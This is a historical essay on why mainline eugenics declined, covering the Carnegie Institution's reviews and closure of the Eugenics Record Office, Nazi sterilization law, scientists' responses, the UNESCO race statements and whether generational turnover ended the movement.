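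Thomas Matthew Morgan suggests that the expectations of rich donors may explain why Davenport was so uncritical. Donors may have encouraged him, but his private letters suggest that he needed little encouragement. In 1924 he wrote to his brother William, a minister who had worked among Italian immigrants in Brooklyn, that poverty, feeblemindedness and a tendency to crime all had "an inherited basis". He wanted the country to select immigrants on that basis.

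While Harriman paid, the office had its own budget and answered to one sympathetic patron. When she gave the office and its endowment to the Carnegie Institution, the decision about whether to keep funding it passed to a scientific body that could consult specialists. The gift also seems to have left the institution free to change course. Diwan (2022), in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory e o Eugenics Record Office (1890-1939)*, quotes articles of incorporation that allowed the trustees to alter the conditions of the work to suit the times, provided the aims stayed similar.

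In 1921 the Carnegie Institution joined the office to Davenport's Station for Experimental Evolution in a new Department of Genetics. According to historical notes reproduced by the DNA Learning Center, the office then began to lose "its unity, purpose and administrative efficiency". But the merger probably also protected it. In its annual report, the Carnegie Institution of Washington (1923) described how one of the department's researchers had traced the origin of a plant species to a doubling of its chromosomes. Because this real genetics came from the same department, under the same director, as the family charts, a trustee who skimmed the report had little reason to ask whether the charts were as good.

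### What the reviewers found

John Merriam, a paleontologist, became president of the Carnegie Institution in 1920. A profile in *Time*'s Science section called him "a veritable tycoon" who, instead of acquiring fortunes, dispensed them through 13 research bodies. In 1923, a few months after Laughlin testified to Congress about immigrants, Merriam reportedly asked geneticists in private about the eugenics work and heard it called second or third rate, but the institution kept funding it.

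Six years later Merriam made the inquiry formal by appointing a committee. Diwan dates the appointment to 1929 and Allen dates the committee's visit to 1930, which are consistent if the visit came some months after the appointment. The committee's members criticized the office for relying on field workers' subjective judgments, and faulted the journal *Eugenical News* for the same weakness. They also objected to Laughlin's part in immigration policy and sterilization laws, which was an old complaint. Diwan traces the first friction between Laughlin and the Carnegie Institution to a 1914 report in which he linked its name to compulsory sterilization.

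Davenport did not treat the committee's visit as a warning, if it was meant as one. In 1932 he presided over the Third International Congress of Eugenics at the American Museum of Natural History, and its published papers give his affiliation as the Carnegie Institution. Laughlin continued to advise the House immigration committee.

Davenport, who was born on 1 June 1866 according to the American Philosophical Society's *A Guide to the Genetics Collections at the APS*, retired on 30 June 1934 at the age of 68. Diwan, who gives his age as 65, thinks the Carnegie Institution probably pushed him out, but at 68 he may have retired by choice. Albert Blakeslee, a plant geneticist, succeeded him as head of the department.

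A second review followed in 1935. Allen gives the year as 1937, but Diwan cites the report itself under 1935, and *Statement on Eugenics Research* (Isaacs, 2020), by the Carnegie Institution's president, gives the same year. A committee member's letter to Merriam is dated 3 July 1935.

The reviewers concluded that the records were subjective and useless for studying genetics. By 1938 the office held about 1.5 million cards. According to the report, the cards had been "extremely little used", judging by the number of publications, and the staff were spending too much time and money on "a futile system for indexing" material that might never be of value. Davenport's field workers had collected the cards on the assumption that someone would eventually find the patterns in them, but after a quarter of a century hardly anyone had.

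The committee wanted the office to do only pure research and to stop promoting sterilization, birth control, racial consciousness and limits on immigration. Diwan adds that the committee recommended cutting the tie to *Eugenical News* and halting all the office's activities. A complete halt is hard to reconcile with doing only pure research, unless the committee meant that the office should stop its current work and start again as something else.

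The letter from the committee member, Columbia University geneticist Leslie Dunn, fits that reading. In *L.C. Dunn letter to President Merriam*, he granted that the office had done pioneering work by collecting family histories before hospitals did. He wrote that if the Carnegie Institution wanted to continue in human heredity, it could now gather much more accurate records with help from medicine and anthropology. If it did not, universities could do much the same research, because only the archives were unique. He saw no particular advantage in Cold Spring Harbor, where living conditions and social life had always been difficult for scientists.

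Dunn was more worried about what such an office could become. Ludmerer's *Genetics and American Society* quotes his letter's description of a recent visit to Germany, where genealogical record offices had turned into "powerful agencies of the state". Dunn thought the Germans had set their program before the science was ready, writing incomplete knowledge into law and leaving no way to correct it. He urged Merriam to keep American research free of "commitment to fixed programs". This objection would have applied to the Record Office even if its cards had been accurate.

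### Four more years

The Record Office stayed open. Laughlin knew what its reviewers thought, because he received a copy of the letter on 1 August, according to the archive entry *Letter (copy) from Dr. L. C. Dunn* (1935). The following May, he accepted "with deep gratitude" an honorary doctorate from the University of Heidelberg, in Nazi Germany (Laughlin, 1936, *H. Laughlin letter to C. Schneider acknowledging honorary degree*). He also continued to work on immigration. Truman State University's *Box C-4-3*, an inventory of his papers, lists his report for the year to June 1939, which has sections on the biology of immigration and on racing ability in thoroughbred horses.

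Merriam finally asked Laughlin to resign just before his own presidency ended, and gave Laughlin's health as the reason. The engineer Vannevar Bush succeeded Merriam on 1 January 1939, according to the Carnegie Institution of Washington's *Carnegie Year Book 37* (1938). Bush also asked Laughlin to resign, but guaranteed his salary to the end of the year. He cut the office's budget by 80 percent, and on 1 July the office became the Genetics Record Office. Laughlin drew up a 1940 budget under the new name, but Bush refused it. The office closed on 31 December 1939, and Laughlin went home to Missouri with enough papers to fill a railroad car.

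Some work continued. SNAC's archival directory entry *Eugenics Record Office* lists the office as active until 1944, and Isaacs dates the end of all the Carnegie Institution's eugenics-related research to the same year.

The length of the Carnegie Institution's delay depends on when it first received unfavorable advice. The closure came 16 years after Merriam's private inquiry in 1923, ten years after the 1929 committee, and a little over four years after the 1935 report. Isaacs writes that "it was not until 1935" that a panel found the research without merit, which implies that the Institution learned of the problem later, and acted on it faster, than it did. In *Model Heredity*, Haney (2024) describes scientists as treating eugenics as a pseudoscience by about 1920. That is about right for the sharpest critics but too early for most scientists, since many geneticists still favored much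 of the policy.

The Carnegie Institution also withdrew quietly. Merriam cited illness, and Bush changed the office's name before closing it. When Davenport died in 1944, the geneticist who then ran Cold Spring Harbor published a tribute to him without the word "eugenics". Isaacs apologized in 2020, 81 years after the office closed. In 1940, a state legislator could have learned that the office had closed without learning that its funder thought its records worthless.

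### Why it closed when it did

Allen credits the closure to the second review, Davenport's retirement and Laughlin's declining health. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia puts more weight on embarrassment at Laughlin's zeal for sterilization and immigration limits as public support for eugenics waned. These explanations overlap, because the reviewers attacked both the data and the politics. Embarrassment explains why Merriam and Bush wanted Laughlin out, but it explains the timing less well, because the Carnegie Institution had been uneasy about him since 1914 and he received his Heidelberg degree two and a half years before Bush arrived.

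The Depression is the weakest explanation for the closure. If a shortage of money had forced it, the closure would probably have come in the early 1930s, when the crisis was at its worst, and the rest of the department would have suffered similarly. But Bush cut the Record Office in 1939, and the Department of Genetics carried on. The Depression may have done more damage to eugenics as an idea. Ludmerer points out that people who had just lost their incomes could no longer argue convincingly that wealth measures genetic fitness.

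The reviews probably established that the office did not deserve the money, but when it lost its funding depended on changes of personnel. Until 1934, closing the office would have meant overruling Davenport, who ran the whole department and had brought in the endowment. Merriam had funded the work for nearly two decades, and ending it would have meant admitting that he should have ended it sooner. Bush had no such history with the office and closed it within a year. Laughlin's illness may have mattered mainly because it let everyone avoid discussing the reviews. This interpretation rests on the timing. Merriam might have closed the office eventually had he stayed, but the 1935 report alone had not led him to do so.

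### Patrons who did not withdraw

Davenport never relied on a single patron. In December 1930, while the Carnegie Institution was examining the Record Office, he wrote to the physician John Harvey Kellogg about a foundation for handicapped children that Kellogg's brother was planning. Davenport wanted it to pay for research as well as treatment, so that scientists could find and reduce the causes of disability.

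The Rockefeller Foundation supported eugenic research in Germany on a larger scale. In the 1920s it helped pay for a psychiatric institute in Munich, where Ernst Rüdin studied the inheritance of mental illness. In 1932 it granted $9,000 over three years to the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Anthropology, Human Heredity and Eugenics in Berlin, partly for research on twins. The grant ran into 1935, two years after the Nazi government passed a sterilization law whose official commentary Rüdin helped write. Rockefeller money for other German science continued later into the decade, so the foundation's withdrawal has no single date.

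The twin grant had some scientific merit. Critics had said for years that pedigrees could not separate heredity from upbringing, and twins offered a partial way to do it. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half on average. If both kinds grow up together and the identical pairs are much more alike in some trait, heredity probably contributes to it. A foundation that judged proposals only on method could reasonably have turned Davenport down and funded the twin research in Berlin. The danger was in how the German state would use the results, and Dunn was unusual in raising that question with a funder.

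The founder of the Pioneer Fund did not want the kind of advice that Merriam had asked for. Wickliffe Draper, heir to a textile machinery fortune, set up the fund in New York in 1937, two years before the Record Office closed, and Laughlin became its first president. Its charter provided for research on heredity and "race betterment", and for educational aid to children whose ancestors were mostly white settlers of the original thirteen states. One of its first projects was to distribute a Nazi propaganda film about hereditary illness to American audiences. Laughlin already had this second patron while the Carnegie Institution was deciding how to remove him.

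One determined donor can keep a small research program alive after every other patron has stopped paying. Draper's fund could not replace the Record Office's buildings, staff and standing in American science, but it could keep the research going without them. From the 1970s it gave grants to Arthur Jensen, after critics had attacked his claims about race and IQ, and *The Bell Curve* cited several researchers who had received the fund's money.

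## What political events did

Some of the most effective opposition to eugenics came before the Nazi crimes that many people believe ended it, and several democracies went on sterilizing people for decades after those crimes. Germany's compulsory sterilization law took effect in January 1934, the regime began killing patients in institutions in 1939, and by the end of 1941 it was murdering Jews on a huge scale.

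### Opposition before Hitler

Pius XI (1930) set out the Catholic position on eugenics in a few paragraphs of *Casti Connubii*, a long letter about marriage. He condemned governments that would forbid people to marry because their children might be defective, or would sterilize people against their will. He called the eugenicists' predictions "conjectures", but his argument did not depend on their being wrong. Public officials, he wrote, have "no direct power over the bodies of their subjects" and may not injure anyone who has committed no crime. He also wrote that people may not choose to give up a bodily function unless the good of the whole body requires it. Catholics therefore had grounds to oppose voluntary as well as compulsory sterilization.

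He accepted some of what eugenicists wanted. He thought it reasonable to advise couples on how to have healthy children, and he agreed that people likely to pass on a serious defect should often be talked out of marrying. *From biopolitics to eugenics*, a study of Vatican rules on reproduction, treats the letter as the Church's condemnation of eugenics, while other historians think he condemned only the methods. The text fits the narrower reading, but a condemnation of the methods was still relevant to legislators, who had to vote on them. The letter came out on 8 January 1931, and the following week The Spectator's *The Encyclical on Marriage* (1931) listed eugenics and "sterilization of the unfit" among the letter's subjects.

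Eugenics Archive credits the Catholic Church with helping to keep eugenic laws out of much of Europe, and adds that its view carried little weight in Protestant America. The pattern of sterilization laws in Europe roughly supports this. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland, all Lutheran, passed such laws between 1929 and 1935, while France, Italy and Spain passed none. But religion was not the only difference. French politicians had worried about their country's low birth rate for decades and had little reason to want fewer births of any kind. Germany passed its law even though about a third of its people were Catholic, because a dictatorship did not need their votes. Mostly Protestant Britain never legalized eugenic sterilization.

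The British bill failed in July 1931, eighteen months before Hitler became chancellor, so Nazism cannot explain its defeat. Class politics explains it better. J. B. S. Haldane, a left-wing geneticist, had complained in 1924 that many members of the Eugenics Education Society fought measures that would help poor children at the expense of the rich. Lancelot Hogben, a biologist at the London School of Economics, accused organized eugenics of snobbery and of obstructing educational progress. Labour members of Parliament could easily guess that the operations would be done on their own constituents.

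But the labor movement was divided. Haldane (1938) mentioned in *Heredity and Politics* that the National Council of Labour Women had recently passed a resolution in favor of sterilizing "defectives". The Brock Committee unanimously recommended voluntary sterilization in 1934, when the German program was already running. Neither group seems to have considered the German example a decisive argument against sterilization. The example may have made ministers less willing to act on the committee's report, but Parliament had already turned down a similar measure before the German program began.

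### The German law of 1933

Hitler's government issued its sterilization law on 14 July 1933. The law, reproduced by German History in Documents and Images as *Law for the Prevention of Offspring with Hereditary Diseases* (1933), lists eight conditions as hereditary: congenital mental deficiency, schizophrenia, manic depression, epilepsy, Huntington's disease, blindness, deafness and serious physical deformity. A further clause covered chronic alcoholics. People could apply for their own sterilization, but a state physician or the head of a hospital, nursing home or prison could also apply on their behalf. A eugenics court of one judge and two physicians decided each case, so the physicians could outvote the judge. If the court ordered the operation, the state physician had to ensure it happened, with help from the police and by "direct force" if nothing else worked.

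*Eugenics and the Genetics Society*, following the historian Stefan Kühl, describes the German measures as modeled on the American situation. Like Harry Laughlin's model law, the German law listed classes of people and sent each case to a court. It was narrower, because it applied only to people with a diagnosis and not to their healthy relatives. Hitler had also read the American lawyer Madison Grant's best-selling book on the superiority of the "Nordic" race, and called it his Bible. Anomaly, in *Race, Eugenics, and the Holocaust*, thinks it is hard to know whether Grant shaped Hitler's views or only helped him justify them.

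However, the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM) traces the Nazi sterilization law to a draft that Prussian health officials wrote in 1932, before the Nazis took power. That draft provided for voluntary sterilization. The Nazis added compulsion, for which the American statutes were the best-known precedent, and an administration that could apply it nationwide. Twenty-four American states had sterilization laws by then, but *Perspectives on Nazi Racism* (Waldinger, 1975), a student paper on how American scientists responded to the Nazis, describes these laws as poorly designed and rarely enforced.

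The usual estimate, given by both USHMM and German History in Documents and Images, is that the Germans sterilized about 400,000 people. Early figures support it. Waldinger cites Nazi officials' counts of 62,463 operations in 1934 and 71,760 in 1935. At that average rate, the total would have reached about 380,000 by the autumn of 1939, when the government largely suspended the program. Operations during the war could account for the rest.

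Foreigners could learn this well before 1945. On 20 December 1933, twelve days before the law took effect, The Evening Star in Washington ran an Associated Press report on its front page. *400,000 Germans to be Sterilized* (1933) gave American readers the approximate total.

Anomaly, citing the historian Robert Proctor, notes that the law made no provision for sterilizing people on racial grounds, and most of the people sterilized under it were non-Jewish Germans. The ban on marriages between Jews and other Germans came separately, in 1935. Foreign eugenicists could therefore approve of the sterilizations while deploring the antisemitism or not discussing it.

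### Silence and protest abroad

Some American eugenicists, including Laughlin, were pleased with what the Germans had done. Most geneticists neither praised nor attacked the German program. Waldinger searched the indexes of American magazines and the *New York Times* for the years up to 1945 and found that a handful of people had written most of what geneticists published against Nazi race doctrine. Only three major American scientific organizations officially condemned it. Waldinger's search misses private letters, such as Leslie Dunn's warning to the Carnegie Institution about the German record offices, but it is a fair measure of what the public could have heard.

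When geneticists did speak, they often pleaded ignorance. Julian Huxley, a British biologist who belonged to the Eugenics Society, wrote in *Harper's* in 1935 that scientists could say nothing of value about inherited differences in intelligence between groups until they could separate the effects of heredity from those of social environment. He was right, and critics had made the same objection to Davenport's pedigrees. But it did little to hinder the Nazis, who were acting without waiting for evidence. Respect for German science also weakened the criticism. The American geneticist Hermann Muller reviewed the standard German textbook on human heredity and called two of its three authors "mouthpieces for the crassest kind of popular prejudice", but he also called the book the best work yet on its subject.

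Waldinger found that more anthropologists than geneticists published criticism of the Nazis, and that they did so more often. They usually attacked Nazi racial doctrine directly, explaining what "race" meant in their field and showing that the Nazis were misusing the word. He suggests that people in each field saw the issue through their own research. Anthropologists studied human groups, and few geneticists did.

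In May 1934 *The Times* quoted a Nazi official, Wilhelm Kube, who defined a Jew as anyone with more than 10 percent of "Jewish blood". E. C. Richardson, a rabbit breeder and member of Britain's Genetical Society, wrote to its president, Haldane, to suggest a public correction. Any geneticist could have written one, since people do not inherit traits in percentages of blood. Haldane had already attacked Nazi ideas in public and sympathized with the proposal, but he thought that "more harm would be done by splitting the society than good by protesting". He told Richardson to submit a motion. On 30 June the society voted ten to five against letting its committee comment on scientific claims about heredity in the press.

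A much larger protest came in 1938, when 1,284 American scientists, including three Nobel laureates and 64 members of the National Academy of Sciences, signed a statement against Nazi policy on science. According to JTA's *Manifesto by 1284 Noted U.S. Scientists Denounces Racialism Fascist Position on Science*, they were answering an article in *Nature* that divided physicists into good "Aryan" experimenters and bad Jewish theorists. By then the German eugenics courts had been at work for more than four years, but scientists came together in such numbers only after an attack on theoretical physics and their Jewish colleagues.

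### The manifesto of 1939

In 1939 a group of geneticists published a joint statement on heredity and politics, after an American news agency, Science Service, asked scientists how the world's population could be improved genetically. Muller drafted the main reply, and 23 British and American scientists signed it, including Haldane, Hogben, Huxley and Theodosius Dobzhansky. Science News reported on it in August in *Plan for Improving Population Drawn by Famed Geneticists* (1939), and *Nature* printed the statement as *Social biology and population improvement* (1939) on 16 September, two weeks after the war began.

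The signers attacked the foundation of mainline eugenics. They argued that nobody could compare the hereditary worth of two people when one had grown up in poverty and the other in comfort, so a society had to give people roughly equal opportunities before it could consider selection. They called for an end to race prejudice and rejected the idea that good or bad genes belong to particular peoples. They also wanted economic security for parents and reliable birth control, including voluntary sterilization.

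The manifesto's signers kept the aim that had defined eugenics since Galton, although some later accounts describe the document as a rejection of eugenics. They wanted people to choose consciously which heredity to pass on, and they named the qualities to favor: health, intelligence, and a temperament suited to cooperation. They hoped that within a fairly small number of generations ordinary people might reach the level of what their contemporaries called genius. This is reform eugenics in its most egalitarian form. The signers had watched Germany sterilize several hundred thousand people, and they concluded that eugenics needed socialism and consent, not that scientists should give it up.

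### What the Nuremberg judges condemned

After the war, the Nuremberg prosecution staff translated the 1933 law into English for use as evidence, and German History in Documents and Images uses that translation. In the Doctors' Trial, from December 1946 to August 1947, American judges tried 23 people, most of them physicians. The charges included the killing of disabled patients and experiments on concentration camp prisoners, among them attempts to find cheap ways to sterilize large numbers of people with X-rays and drugs.

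The Nuremberg judges did not rule that sterilizing people under the 1933 law was a crime in itself. Such a ruling would have been awkward, since more than twenty American states had comparable laws and the Supreme Court had upheld Virginia's in *Buck v. Bell*, which the defense lawyers cited. The judgment is best known for the Nuremberg Code, a set of rules for medical experiments that begins with the subject's voluntary consent. The code did not apply to a surgeon who sterilized an inmate on a state board's order, because he was not performing an experiment.

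The United Nations came closer in 1948 with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Article 16 gives adults the right to marry and found a family "without any limitation due to race, nationality or religion". Anomaly reasonably takes this to imply opposition to forced sterilization, but the article does not list disability or illness, the grounds that American sterilization boards used.

Even critics of the German program did not always object to the coercion. After the war, the British psychiatrist Eliot Slater recalled in *Modern Tendencies in Eugenics* that Haldane and the Swedish geneticist Gunnar Dahlberg had argued against repressive measures because they would have little effect. For mental defect, the reason was the scarcity of affected parents, which British doctors had also raised against Fisher's estimate. Similarly, most people who become insane have sane parents and have had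 most of their own children before they fall ill, so sterilizing them after diagnosis would come too late to have much effect. These are good reasons to expect sterilization to fail, but they are not objections to forcing it on people if it worked.

### The UNESCO statements on race

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, directly challenged race doctrine. It convened a committee in Paris in December 1949 to summarize what scientists knew about race, and published the committee's statement on 18 July 1950. Newspapers in more than 18 countries printed it. Most of the committee's members were sociologists, partly because several biologists had withdrawn at the last minute. The committee wrote that the range of mental capacities was "much the same" in all ethnic groups, and that biology supported an ethic of universal brotherhood because people are born with a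 drive to cooperate.

UNESCO's *The Race Concept* (1952) reports that physical anthropologists and geneticists accepted the text's general spirit and main conclusions but objected that it confused race as a biological fact with race as a social idea. They also denied that anyone had proved the absence of mental differences between races. The sentence about universal brotherhood drew the most complaints. Some readers took the dispute as a victory for racism, so UNESCO called a second meeting in June 1951, made up entirely of physical anthropologists and geneticists, preferably ones who had disagreed with the original text. The participants included Dunn, Haldane and Dahlberg.

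The new text was more cautious. Its drafters allowed that some inborn capacities might be more common in one group than another, "though not proved". They still found no basis for believing that groups differ in their innate capacity for intellectual and emotional development. They also found no evidence that mixture between races does biological harm, although Davenport had claimed such harm after his study in Jamaica. Equality of opportunity and equality before the law, they wrote, do not depend on people being equal in endowment. This answered the critics' best point. If the case for equal rights had rested on equal average ability, a single convincing study showing a difference would have threatened it.

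UNESCO then sent the text to other specialists and printed their replies. Twenty-three approved it without reservation, including William Castle, whose *Genetics and Eugenics* had been a college textbook in 1916. At least 29 agreed with its general direction but had criticisms. The British geneticist Kenneth Mather condemned Nazi race theory but said he would be surprised if groups did not differ in average mental capacity, and thought that denying the possibility added nothing to the case against racism. Lionel Penrose wanted scientists to stop using the word "race" for human groups and to speak instead of populations, which they could define precisely. Four people opposed the statement, among them Ronald Fisher and the geneticist C. D. Darlington, who had signed the 1939 manifesto. Fisher insisted that human groups differ in inborn intellectual and emotional capacity.

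None of the nine points in the 1951 statement mentions eugenics or sterilization. A scientist could endorse all of it and still think the state should discourage people with hereditary defects from having children. Huxley contributed to its final wording, and in 1959 he became president of the Eugenics Society.

### Did Nazism end eugenics?

Kenneth Ludmerer's history is usually taken to argue that the growth of genetics brought eugenics down, which would mean the movement was already fading before anyone connected it with Nazi crimes. Eugenics Archive instead holds that eugenic programs "continued unabated" in the United States until their association with the Nazis discredited them. More recent historians doubt that either genetics or the Nazi association ended eugenics, and they emphasize how much of it continued.

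The case for an early decline is strong for Davenport's methods, which had lost their scientific standing in the United States by the mid-1930s. The neurologists' report of 1936 and the Carnegie Institution's two reviews came before the Holocaust, though Dunn already had Germany in mind in 1935. Some of Davenport's beliefs lasted longer. Provine (1986), a historian of genetics, found no change in geneticists' attitudes to race differences between 1925 and 1939. Laughlin's critics had shown that his statistics did not prove Italians were born criminals, but many of them still thought that races probably differed in inherited mental traits. The war and its aftermath seem to have mattered more on that question than the criticism of the 1920s.

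The history of sterilization laws is evidence against the claim that Nazism was decisive. Newspapers reported the German program in 1933, yet Norway, Sweden and Finland passed their own laws in 1934 and 1935, and Eugenics Archive itself notes that American states continued to enact new ones until the war. The full revelation of Nazi crimes in 1945 did not lead governments to repeal their laws either. Denmark and Norway kept theirs for more than twenty years after liberation, although five years of German occupation had given them better reason than most to reject anything that resembled Nazi policy.

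People could keep these laws because they saw Nazi eugenics as different from their own. How different it was depends partly on how closely the genocide was tied to the eugenic program. Anomaly argues that the Holocaust was not an extension of Nazi eugenics, because the regime gave different reasons for it and authorized it through different channels. But he also quotes the historian Henry Friedlander, who concluded that the killing of disabled patients served as a model for the murder of the Jews. It had shown Nazi leaders that mass murder was feasible and that ordinary people would carry it out. Friedlander's evidence makes the connection hard to dismiss. But it ran through the killing centers, and few American or Scandinavian officials would have seen those as similar to an operating room in a state hospital.

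The association with Nazism most clearly changed what scientists were willing to say in public, and even that change was uneven. In 1948 Fisher wrote in a reference for a German geneticist that the Nazis had "sincerely wished to benefit the German racial stock". Dunn, by contrast, turned away from eugenics, as the anthropologist Jonathan Marks describes in *The eugenics movement*. In the 1920s Dunn and Edmund Sinnott had written a genetics textbook with a chapter that discussed eliminating inferior human stock. They dropped the chapter from editions published after the Depression began. After the Nazis came to power, Dunn became an outspoken critic of racist biology. When he published a history of genetics in 1965, he left out the eugenics movement.

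## Whether generational turnover ended it

By the time Leslie Dunn left the eugenics movement out of his 1965 history, the movement's best-known founders had been dead for more than twenty years. Perhaps the believers grew old and their successors never shared the belief. Max Planck, the German physicist who began quantum theory, thought science usually changed this way. In a memoir published in English in 1950, he wrote that a new scientific truth wins "because its opponents eventually die". This claim is now called Planck's principle.

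### The founders and their replacements

Two of the American leaders did no research on heredity. Madison Grant was the lawyer whose book Hitler admired. Henry Fairfield Osborn, a paleontologist, wrote a preface to that book and ran the American Museum of Natural History, where the eugenics congresses of 1921 and 1932 met. The table lists their careers alongside those of the three researchers who did most to build mainline eugenics.

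| Founder | Born | Left main post | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karl Pearson | 1857 | 1933 | 1936 |
| Henry Fairfield Osborn | 1857 | 1933 | 1935 |
| Madison Grant | 1865 | no research post | 1937 |
| Charles Davenport | 1866 | 1934 | 1944 |
| Harry Laughlin | 1880 | 1939 | 1943 |

All five men were active when the Carnegie Institution's first committee visited Cold Spring Harbor in 1930. By the time the Record Office closed at the end of 1939, three of them were dead, Davenport had retired and Laughlin had lost his job. These dates appear to fit Planck's principle well, but Laughlin's exit cannot have caused the decline, because the Carnegie Institution pushed him out after its reviewers had condemned the office's work.

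The critics' ages are a bigger problem for the principle. If mainline eugenics had been the belief of one generation, its opponents should have been younger than its supporters, but several of the most important were not. Franz Boas was eight years older than Davenport, and Herbert Jennings was only two years younger. Davenport, Henry Goddard and Thomas Hunt Morgan were born within four months of one another in 1866. Goddard recanted, Morgan became a critic, and Davenport never changed his mind.

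A founder's successor sometimes shared his views. When Pearson retired in 1933, University College London gave his chair to Ronald Fisher, who was 43. Fisher was a far better geneticist than Pearson and at least as committed a eugenicist. Galton's bequest had endowed a professorship of eugenics, which limited the college's choice. Davenport's job at Cold Spring Harbor, by contrast, was to run a department of genetics, so the Carnegie Institution could give it to a plant geneticist.

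William Bateson's death in February 1926 even helped the eugenicists. He had co-founded Britain's Genetical Society in 1919 and agreed with many of their aims, but he wanted genetics kept apart from eugenics. In 1921 he told the Eugenics Education Society that alliances between pure and applied science were as dangerous as those of spiders, in which one partner tends to get eaten. A year after his death, according to *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*, Fisher and four other members of both societies sent the geneticists a letter asking them to join the eugenicists. Within a month the Eugenics Society had elected four of the geneticists, including Edith Rebecca Saunders, the Genetical Society's surviving co-founder. Bateson had been an obstacle to eugenics, whereas Planck's remark assumes that the people who die are the ones in the way of progress.

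### Fisher, Haldane and Penrose

Three later presidents of the Genetical Society, all born between 1890 and 1898, held very different views of eugenics. J. B. S. Haldane was president from 1932 to 1936, Fisher from 1940 to 1943 and Lionel Penrose from 1955 to 1958. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* attributes the differences partly to how, when and where each man learned genetics.

Fisher went to Cambridge in 1909 to study mathematics and taught himself heredity from the books of Bateson and Reginald Punnett. Punnett had ended his 1905 textbook with the line "Education is to man what manure is to the pea." He meant that schooling improves the person who gets it but leaves the next generation unchanged, so lasting progress has to come from breeding. Punnett was right that children do not inherit what their parents learned at school, but his conclusion does not follow, because a society can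 send every generation to school, just as a gardener can manure every crop.

The eugenicists also gave Fisher his start. During the First World War, when he was a schoolteacher outside London, the Eugenics Education Society paid his weekly train fare and £100 a year for about a quarter of his working time. He catalogued its library, reviewed dozens of genetics books for its journal and wrote much of his early work in its offices, including the 1918 paper in which he showed that many Mendelian factors acting together could produce the family resemblances Pearson had measured. His calculations attributed little of the variation to the environment. His most important book, *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), ends with a eugenic theory of why civilizations decline, and he insisted in the preface that those chapters were inseparable from the rest.

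Haldane arrived at Oxford in 1911, also to read mathematics, and attended the biology lectures of Edwin Goodrich. Goodrich belonged to the circle of W. F. R. Weldon, a biologist who had been Mendelism's ablest critic until his death in 1906. Goodrich's students learned that every visible trait is both inherited and acquired. If one child does better than another when both grow up in comfortable homes, the gap might still shrink or reverse in poor homes. Haldane made this point to specialists and general readers for decades. In 1924, he began a discussion of differences between the children of rich and poor by saying that nobody could settle the role of heredity "on a priori grounds".

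That did not make him an opponent of eugenics. He helped found Oxford's eugenics society in 1914, and although he attacked the movement's class bias, he stayed open to the scientific control of human evolution all his life.

Penrose came to genetics last and by the longest route. He grew up in a Quaker family, served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, went to Vienna to study Freud's ideas and then trained as a doctor. In 1931 he took a research post at an institution in Colchester. His survey of 1,280 patients there, published in 1938, found that mental defect had many causes, some genetic and some not. He also studied phenylketonuria, a recessive condition in which the body cannot process one component of protein, and which is about as close as medicine has come to the single recessive trait Davenport was looking for. Yet since the 1950s doctors have been able to prevent most of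 the mental damage with a special diet, so even in this condition heredity did not determine the outcome.

Unlike Haldane, Penrose rejected the aim of eugenics. He doubted that any group of experts could decide which traits were desirable, and he enjoyed turning the eugenicists' logic against them. In 1949 he told the Eugenics Society that the poor families it worried about were the fittest in the biological sense, because they were having the most children. Two years later the society's leaders considered his public statements "just about our most serious problem".

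Since the three men were close in age, a generational difference cannot explain their disagreement. Their training explains some of it, but not every case fits. Lancelot Hogben, the harshest critic of British eugenics in the early 1930s, had studied at Cambridge, as Fisher had. Julian Huxley studied biology at Oxford, where Haldane later studied, and became president of the Eugenics Society. Politics explains their views at least as well as training does, since Haldane and Hogben were on the left and Fisher was a conservative. Three cases are too few to separate the two influences. Training probably affected which questions each man thought were still open, and politics affected how much he minded the answers.

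Fisher never gave up eugenics either. He resigned from the Eugenics Society's council in 1941 because he thought the society was ignoring scientists and giving way to the reformers, who stressed the environment. He published little on eugenics after the war, but he held the Cambridge chair of genetics until 1957.

### The German chairs

Established eugenicists should have lost power fastest in Germany, where the regime that had backed them collapsed in 1945 and foreign armies occupied the country. Universities could have started again with new people.

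Otmar von Verschuer, a specialist in twin research six years younger than Fisher, directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Anthropology in Berlin from 1942. His former assistant Josef Mengele sent the institute blood samples and body parts from prisoners at Auschwitz. After the war a tribunal classed Verschuer as a mere "fellow traveler" of the Nazis and fined him. In 1948 Fisher wrote him a reference that excused the Nazis and vouched for the "unquestioned value" of Verschuer's prewar research. In 1951 the University of Münster made Verschuer its professor of human genetics, and he stayed until 1965.

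Fritz Lenz found a new university post even sooner. He had held a chair of racial hygiene in Berlin and co-written the textbook that Hermann Muller both praised and denounced in the 1930s. The University of Göttingen gave him a post in human heredity in 1946, which he kept until he retired in 1955.

One likely reason is that few people in Germany had the training to teach human genetics without having worked in the Nazi system. A foreign reference from a scientist of Fisher's rank must also have helped. One of those few, Hans Nachtsheim, a Berlin geneticist who had never joined the Nazi party, still argued for eugenic sterilization after the war.

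Widukind Lenz, Fritz Lenz's son, succeeded Verschuer at Münster in 1965. He was a pediatrician best known for showing in 1961 that thalidomide caused birth defects. His appointment gives Planck's principle some support, because a man with very different research interests took over the chair. But the change came twenty years after the end of the Nazi state, through an ordinary retirement.

### Do older scientists resist new ideas?

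Planck's principle makes two independent claims, that established scientists seldom change their minds and that a field changes once they are gone. Researchers have tested the first claim by checking whether older scientists were later to accept a famous new theory.

In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond compared the ages of British scientists who accepted evolution in the decade after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) with the ages of those who did not. The holdouts were about ten years older on average, but ages varied so much within both groups that a man's age was a poor guide to his opinion. According to Fischer's *Max Planck on innovation and age*, a later analysis of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 found that age had no influence.

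The evidence from geology is worse for Planck's claim. Alfred Wegener, a German scientist, had proposed before the First World War that continents move, and most American geologists rejected the idea for half a century. Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* puts the shift from fringe theory to full acceptance at ten years, ending around 1969, "with nary a funeral in sight". The physicist James Trefil puts it at less than five, counting from the magnetic measurements of the ocean floor in the mid-1960s, and credits the data for the change. Plate tectonics also supplied a mechanism for moving the continents, which Wegener had lacked. Fischer cites a study which found that older geologists accepted the theory sooner than younger ones. Perhaps a professor with a secure job risked less by backing a theory that might still fail.

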